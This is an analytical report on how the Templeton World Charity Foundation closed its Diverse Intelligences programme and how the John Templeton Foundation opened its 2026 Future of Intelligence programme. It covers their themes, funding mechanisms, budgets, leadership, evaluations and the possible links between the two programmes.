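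TWCF had become less ambitious about general theories. Beyond the Turing Test had called for a "unified explanatory description" of animal and machine intelligence, and Das had expected testable frameworks. In 2025 TWCF mentioned general principles of natural intelligence only as something to explore later if the fellows' projects succeeded. TWCF evidently didn't think DI's researchers had found a common theory, though they may well have made progress on particular ones.

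The fellowships also let new researchers award grants. Each fellowship was worth up to $350,000 before overheads, including $200,000 for the fellow's own research and $100,000 for the fellow to award in at least four small grants for new collaborations. Two tenured researchers had to nominate each candidate and act as mentors, and at least one needed a connection to DI.

### How TWCF began to close the programme

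Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) was planning for the end of its funding before it announced the fellowships. Its *Diverse Intelligences Research Hub Application Guidance*, with drafts due in November 2024, asked universities to propose centres that could sustain the community "long after TWCF funding ends". TWCF offered two or three grants of up to $800,000 each for two years. The hubs could then apply for at least $1 million more, but half of the follow-on funding would have to come from outside the Templeton charities.

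The public announcement came on 23 October 2025. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *TWCF Launches Three Global Diverse Intelligences Research Hubs* (2025) said that DI was approaching the end of its active grantmaking and that three hubs would share nearly $2.8 million:

- Princeton University's hub compares AI with human and animal minds. Its researchers plan to use methods from psychology to test AI systems, and to study why people can learn from so much less data.
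- The University of St Andrews works with Indiana University on subjects that include plant and swarm intelligence, creativity and AGI, and hosts DISI.
- Macquarie University's hub, under the honeybee researcher Andrew Barron, studies culture, collective decisions and the conditions in which human thinking flourishes.

The University of St Andrews received the largest share, $1.19 million, according to its *Funding success for the Global Centre for Diverse Intelligences* (2025). All three hubs plan to work on AI, and St Andrews lists AGI as a separate theme. AI is much more central to DI than it was when Das described the programme in 2020.

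Explaining why TWCF wanted the community to continue, Virginia Cooper, its adviser for discovery science, said that DI could become more than "a small group of TWCF-funded grantees", and Nick Higgs, the vice president for strategy and programs, called the hubs an investment in the future. The only reason TWCF gave for closing DI was that it was moving to "new strategic directions". It did not say that the programme had failed or become too expensive.

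A month later, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *TWCF Requests Bold Research Ideas* (2025) explained that the five-year flourishing strategy had ended and that Higgs had joined about six months earlier to help write a broader one. He therefore arrived after TWCF had started to plan for DI's end, and probably inherited the decision. TWCF expected to choose three or four new priorities, each worth $5 million to $20 million over five to seven years. It asked researchers for short pitches by 13 February 2026.

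TWCF could still return to research on intelligence through this route. According to CSDE's *Global Call for Ideas* (2026), a notice from a research centre at the University of Washington, TWCF said it would consider ideas outside its current priorities. Higgs gave intelligent life elsewhere in the universe as an example of a suitable question.

DI's remaining money will be spent over a few more years. The fellows could start their research in January 2026 and have up to 30 months to finish it. That month, the St Andrews hub also offered six grants of up to £40,000 each from its TWCF award (Global Research Centre for Diverse Intelligences, *Small Research Project Grants call guidance*, 2026).

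### Two evaluations

TWCF has paid for two outside evaluations of DI. The first, by the company Worldview Studio, cost $260,000 and ran from July 2022 to December 2023. In *Measurement, evaluation, learning, and increasing impact in TWCF's Diverse Intelligences initiative*, TWCF asked the company to assess DI's effects on scholarship and on the wider world, what DISI had done for the students and postdocs who attended, and how well TWCF had chosen its research topics. TWCF does not appear to have published the results. Worldview Studio was not fully independent, since it also ran the foundation's 2022 workshop on the future of intelligence.

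The second evaluator, Triple Line Consulting, began work in July 2026 on a contract worth $259,660. It will look mainly at the fellowships and hubs, but Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Diverse Intelligences Strategic Evaluation* also asks for recommendations on DI's "future potential". Triple Line proposes to collect evidence of changes in the field and then assess how much DI contributed to them. This method suits a programme that has mainly built a community, though it is hard to know what the same researchers would have done without the money. Interim findings are due in April 2027 and the final report in May 2028, by which time TWCF will probably have chosen the priorities that replace DI.

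## The John Templeton Foundation's own programme on intelligence in 2026

While TWCF was closing DI, the John Templeton Foundation (JTF) opened a larger programme on much the same subject. Universities were advertising the programme, originally called the Intelligence Venture, to their researchers by the end of April 2026. According to its web page, *Intelligence*, JTF will award more than $60 million over three years through all six of its funding areas.

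By the autumn, JTF had renamed the venture Future of Intelligence. The John Templeton Foundation's *'Intelligence Everywhere' to Bring Together Scientists and Filmmakers in Santa Monica* (2026) announced that it would launch publicly in California on 3 October. It is the first programme of Templeton Futures, JTF's new heading for work that cuts across its funding areas. It was still the only one when JTF published Stephen Law's essay *Why Bother Thinking When Machines Can Think Better?* on 23 October.

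The media company Big Think produced the launch with JTF and describes it in *Case Study / Intelligence Everywhere*. About 300 guests heard six talks, walked past glowing sculptures of a human figure, a stag and an octopus, and listened to music made from the electrical activity of plants. Diana Reiss spoke about dolphins, Felicity Muth about bees, Dora Biro about intelligence in groups and Athena Aktipis about cooperation in the evolution of complex life. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google covered AI, and the screenwriter Jon Spaihts imagined a future full of other minds. Videos of the talks drew more than 2.1 million views in a week, 1.8 million of them for Reiss's talk.

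### The four themes

To explain why intelligence should be studied now, JTF begins with the old belief that human beings are the pinnacle of intelligence. Biologists have found subtler kinds of intelligence in cells, plants and animals, complexity theorists have found it in swarms and societies, and machines are developing powers that JTF describes as "outstripping our own". Only the point about machines explains the timing, because Pranab Das was already making similar points about animals and groups for DI in 2020, when he thought artificial general intelligence was unlikely any time soon.

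The John Templeton Foundation divides the subject into four themes:

- The Story of Intelligence covers how philosophical and religious traditions have understood intelligence, how it relates to agency, consciousness and personhood, and how books and films shape people's idea of it.
- The Diversity of Intelligence covers the many forms found in cells, animals and machines. JTF asks what these forms have in common and what is distinctive about the human one.
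- The Plurality of Intelligence is about groups, from bee colonies to social networks and prediction markets. JTF wants to know how groups gain abilities that their members lack, why some work well and others badly, and what happens when different species or types of mind work together.
- The Future of Intelligence is about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and about extending human thought through brain implants or genetic changes. JTF notes that some people expect superintelligence to end disease and others expect it to end humanity. It asks "whose hand should be on the wheel?"

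Most of the questions in the programme's first three themes would suit a project on animals or the history of ideas as well as one on AI. However, the programme now has almost the same name as its fourth theme, which could give the impression that it is mainly about AI.

### How researchers apply

Every applicant starts with an Online Funding Inquiry. Arizona State University's *Two funding paths from John Templeton Foundation* (2026) describes this as the first stage of a competitive review, a brief form covering the project's significance, approach, team, timeline and budget. Applicants generally choose one of JTF's funding areas. To be considered for the intelligence programme as well, they select an option in the online portal.

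Each area therefore had its own terms for 2026. A funding notice from the Technion, an Israeli university, lists the topics in all six areas, and JTF's pages give the details for four of them.

| JTF funding area | What it invited on intelligence in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Character Virtue Development | Intelligence, as one of three topics |
| Individual Freedom & Free Markets | No separate topic |
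| Life Sciences | Diverse, collective and technological intelligence |
| Mathematical & Physical Sciences | Searches for extraterrestrial technology |
| Public Engagement | Films, audio, print and events about intelligence |
| Religion, Science, & Society | Theological, philosophical and social-scientific research on the four themes |

The free-markets area is the exception. UC Santa Cruz's *Open Call John Templeton Foundation Online Funding Inquiry (OFI)* (2026) also lists only education, research and "freedom catalysts" under that area. JTF still counts it as part of the programme, and a study of prediction markets could probably qualify under the third theme.

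Public Engagement was the area that focused most on intelligence. For the 2026 cycle, the John Templeton Foundation said that all the area's proposals for content, such as films and podcasts, should address the subject. This condition did not apply to the university courses it also funds, or to its funding for the development of future "thought leaders". JTF's own podcast had already released episodes on convergent, artificial and collective intelligence between late April and late May that year.

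The John Templeton Foundation's Religion, Science, & Society area set a deadline of 15 July 2026 and offered grants from less than $260,000 for a small study to $2.5 million for a large collaboration. The physical sciences area had the same upper limit. At that size, $60 million would fund only 24 projects, so the foundation will presumably make many smaller grants.

Researchers can enter this open call without an eminent scholar's recommendation, which avoids the main weakness of TWCF's champions mechanism. But the call makes it harder to combine disciplines, because a biologist's project on intelligence had to fit one of the two existing Life Sciences sub-areas, Emergent Properties or Genetics and Genomics. JTF encourages mixed teams and promises grantees chances to meet colleagues from other fields, but it has not announced anything as substantial as DISI.

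### Who runs the programme

The John Templeton Foundation (2025) announced that Timothy Dalrymple would become its president on 31 July 2025. He succeeded Heather Templeton Dill, who had reached the ten-year limit on her term. Dalrymple is a philosopher of religion who wrote his Harvard doctorate on suffering, and his previous job was chief executive of the magazine Christianity Today.

In *Unexpected Paths Lead to Unexpected Joys*, a John Templeton Foundation (JTF) podcast interview from November 2025, Dalrymple said he liked to think of JTF as "early-stage investors" in ideas that might change whole fields. JTF uses the same language for the programme, which it first called a "Venture" and described as a portfolio of investments. He didn't mention the programme in the interview, and JTF doesn't credit anyone with the idea on its pages. But the programme opened within nine months of his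 arrival, and a president would almost certainly have had a large part in a commitment of this size.

It is less clear who manages the intelligence programme from day to day. Nobody on JTF's staff list has the title of head of the programme. Matthew Walhout, the vice president and chief programs officer, is the most likely person, since his job covers JTF's programmes in general. The contacts on each funding area's page are responsible for that area, so John Cunningham, Kristen Johnson and David Nassar, who are listed on the Public Engagement page, don't necessarily run the whole programme.

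### Two grants from 2026

JTF made at least two large grants in 2026 that fit the programme's themes, though it may not have made either grant under the programme.

The larger grant, worth $4.2 million, went to a team led by the University of Rochester. The university's *Can AI want something?* (2026), published on 30 June, explains that the money will launch an institute to investigate how life differs from machines. Bacteria swim towards food and birds build nests, apparently for purposes of their own, whereas a machine does what people programmed it to do. The subject would fit easily under The Diversity of Intelligence. However, the university announced the grant two weeks before the July deadline in Religion, Science, & Society, so the team probably applied in an earlier round.

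The other grant went to the University of Notre Dame. Heinzekehr reports in *John Templeton Foundation awards Institute for Ethics and the Common Good* that it provides $2.04 million to support faculty members who are developing courses on human flourishing in the age of powerful AI. Meghan Sullivan, the philosopher who directs the institute, said that AI had raised questions about what it means to teach, to learn and to be human. JTF could have paid for these courses through the part of Public Engagement that did not have to address intelligence.

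The headlines and summaries of both announcements mention the foundation but not Future of Intelligence. JTF may still count the two grants towards its $60 million, in which case they already account for about a tenth of it.

### How the money compares with DI's

JTF plans to spend at least $60 million on its programme over three years, or $20 million a year. TWCF spent about $40 million on DI over roughly eight and a half years, or $4.7 million a year. JTF's planned annual spending is a little more than four times TWCF's, and nearly four times the average for each of JTF's own twelve priorities in 2019.

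The practical difference may be smaller. TWCF made about three quarters of its DI grants by August 2020, and if those were of average size, it was spending nearly $7 million a year in that period. JTF's figure is also planned spending, some of which would probably have gone to similar work anyway. JTF told life scientists that "a portion of our funding" would go to the programme, which suggests that the funding areas are contributing from their existing budgets, and it was already paying for research on agency, consciousness and the search for life beyond Earth. The $60 million is therefore a better measure of how much JTF now cares about the subject than of new money for it.

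### AI and the "fabric of reality"

The two programmes differ most in their approach to AI. DI largely left the development of AI to technology companies, whereas JTF is willing to help make it more capable. In *Mathematical & Physical Sciences*, JTF invites researchers whose projects are "designed to advance AI capacities" to apply to the intelligence programme. It also invites life scientists to work on computer hardware modelled on the brain and on AI models with "self-improvement loops".

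This fits awkwardly with the fourth theme. Many people who fear superintelligence expect it to come from AI that improves itself, so JTF could be paying to speed up its arrival while also paying scholars to ask who should control it. However, $20 million a year, most of it probably for other subjects, is unlikely to change how fast AI develops. In Life Sciences, JTF welcomes an ethical component in projects on artificial intelligence or consciousness but limits it to 20 per cent of the budget. The limit is sensible if JTF wants its science money to pay for science, since ethicists can apply elsewhere in the programme.

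JTF is also more willing than TWCF was to ask about the ultimate nature of things, such as whether intelligence might be "written into the fabric of reality itself". TWCF mentioned "cosmic" intelligence in its 2025 fellowship call, but most of its questions were about particular animals, people and machines. JTF's question is closer to Sir John's belief that the universe is an outward manifestation of God. People who suspect the Templeton charities of mixing religion with science will probably like it even less than DI's question about worship in chimpanzees.

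Theologians and cell biologists can both win money from the John Templeton Foundation's programme, but the foundation judges them by different standards. Religion, Science, & Society asks researchers to state which conception of intelligence they are using, and accepts a divine one. Life Sciences prefers projects that use real biological data and make testable predictions.

Its most speculative request is for searches for alien technology, a subject that interested Sir John. Researchers could look for laser pulses, as the physicist Charles Townes suggested, for signs of the huge engineering works that Freeman Dyson imagined, or for relics in our solar system. JTF admits that all of these searches are unlikely to succeed. DI's nearest equivalent was a grant for a much more modest project, a SETI Institute researcher's study of humpback whale calls.

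### Whether JTF is continuing DI

JTF does not present Future of Intelligence as a continuation of DI. It mentions neither DI nor TWCF on the programme's page or in its 2026 guidance for the life sciences, the physical sciences, public engagement or religion.

There are still reasons to suspect a handover. TWCF announced in October 2025 that DI was nearing the end of its grantmaking, and JTF's call was open about six months later. JTF has a theme called The Diversity of Intelligence and asks for work on "artificial, diverse, and collective forms of intelligence". "Diverse" is odd in that list, because a single form of intelligence can be artificial or collective but can't really be diverse. The phrase makes more sense if its writer had DI's name in mind.

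Some people and projects also connect the two programmes. Dora Biro, who spoke at the launch, had received a DI grant. Heather Templeton Dill is a trustee of TWCF and still works at JTF as director of the Templeton Prize. JTF lists DISI among its own projects. TWCF's 2022 workshop on the future of intelligence, held during its conference on human flourishing, covered how artificial and collective intelligence might evolve together with human intelligence, which now describes JTF's third and fourth themes well.

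None of this shows that the two charities had a plan. They had the same founder and overlapping leadership, so they were likely to share interests, and by 2026 any foundation concerned with human nature had reason to think about AI. TWCF was also preparing for DI's end eight months before Dalrymple took over at JTF. It is unlikely to have told the research hubs to find half of their follow-on funding outside the Templeton charities if it had expected JTF to pay the whole cost.
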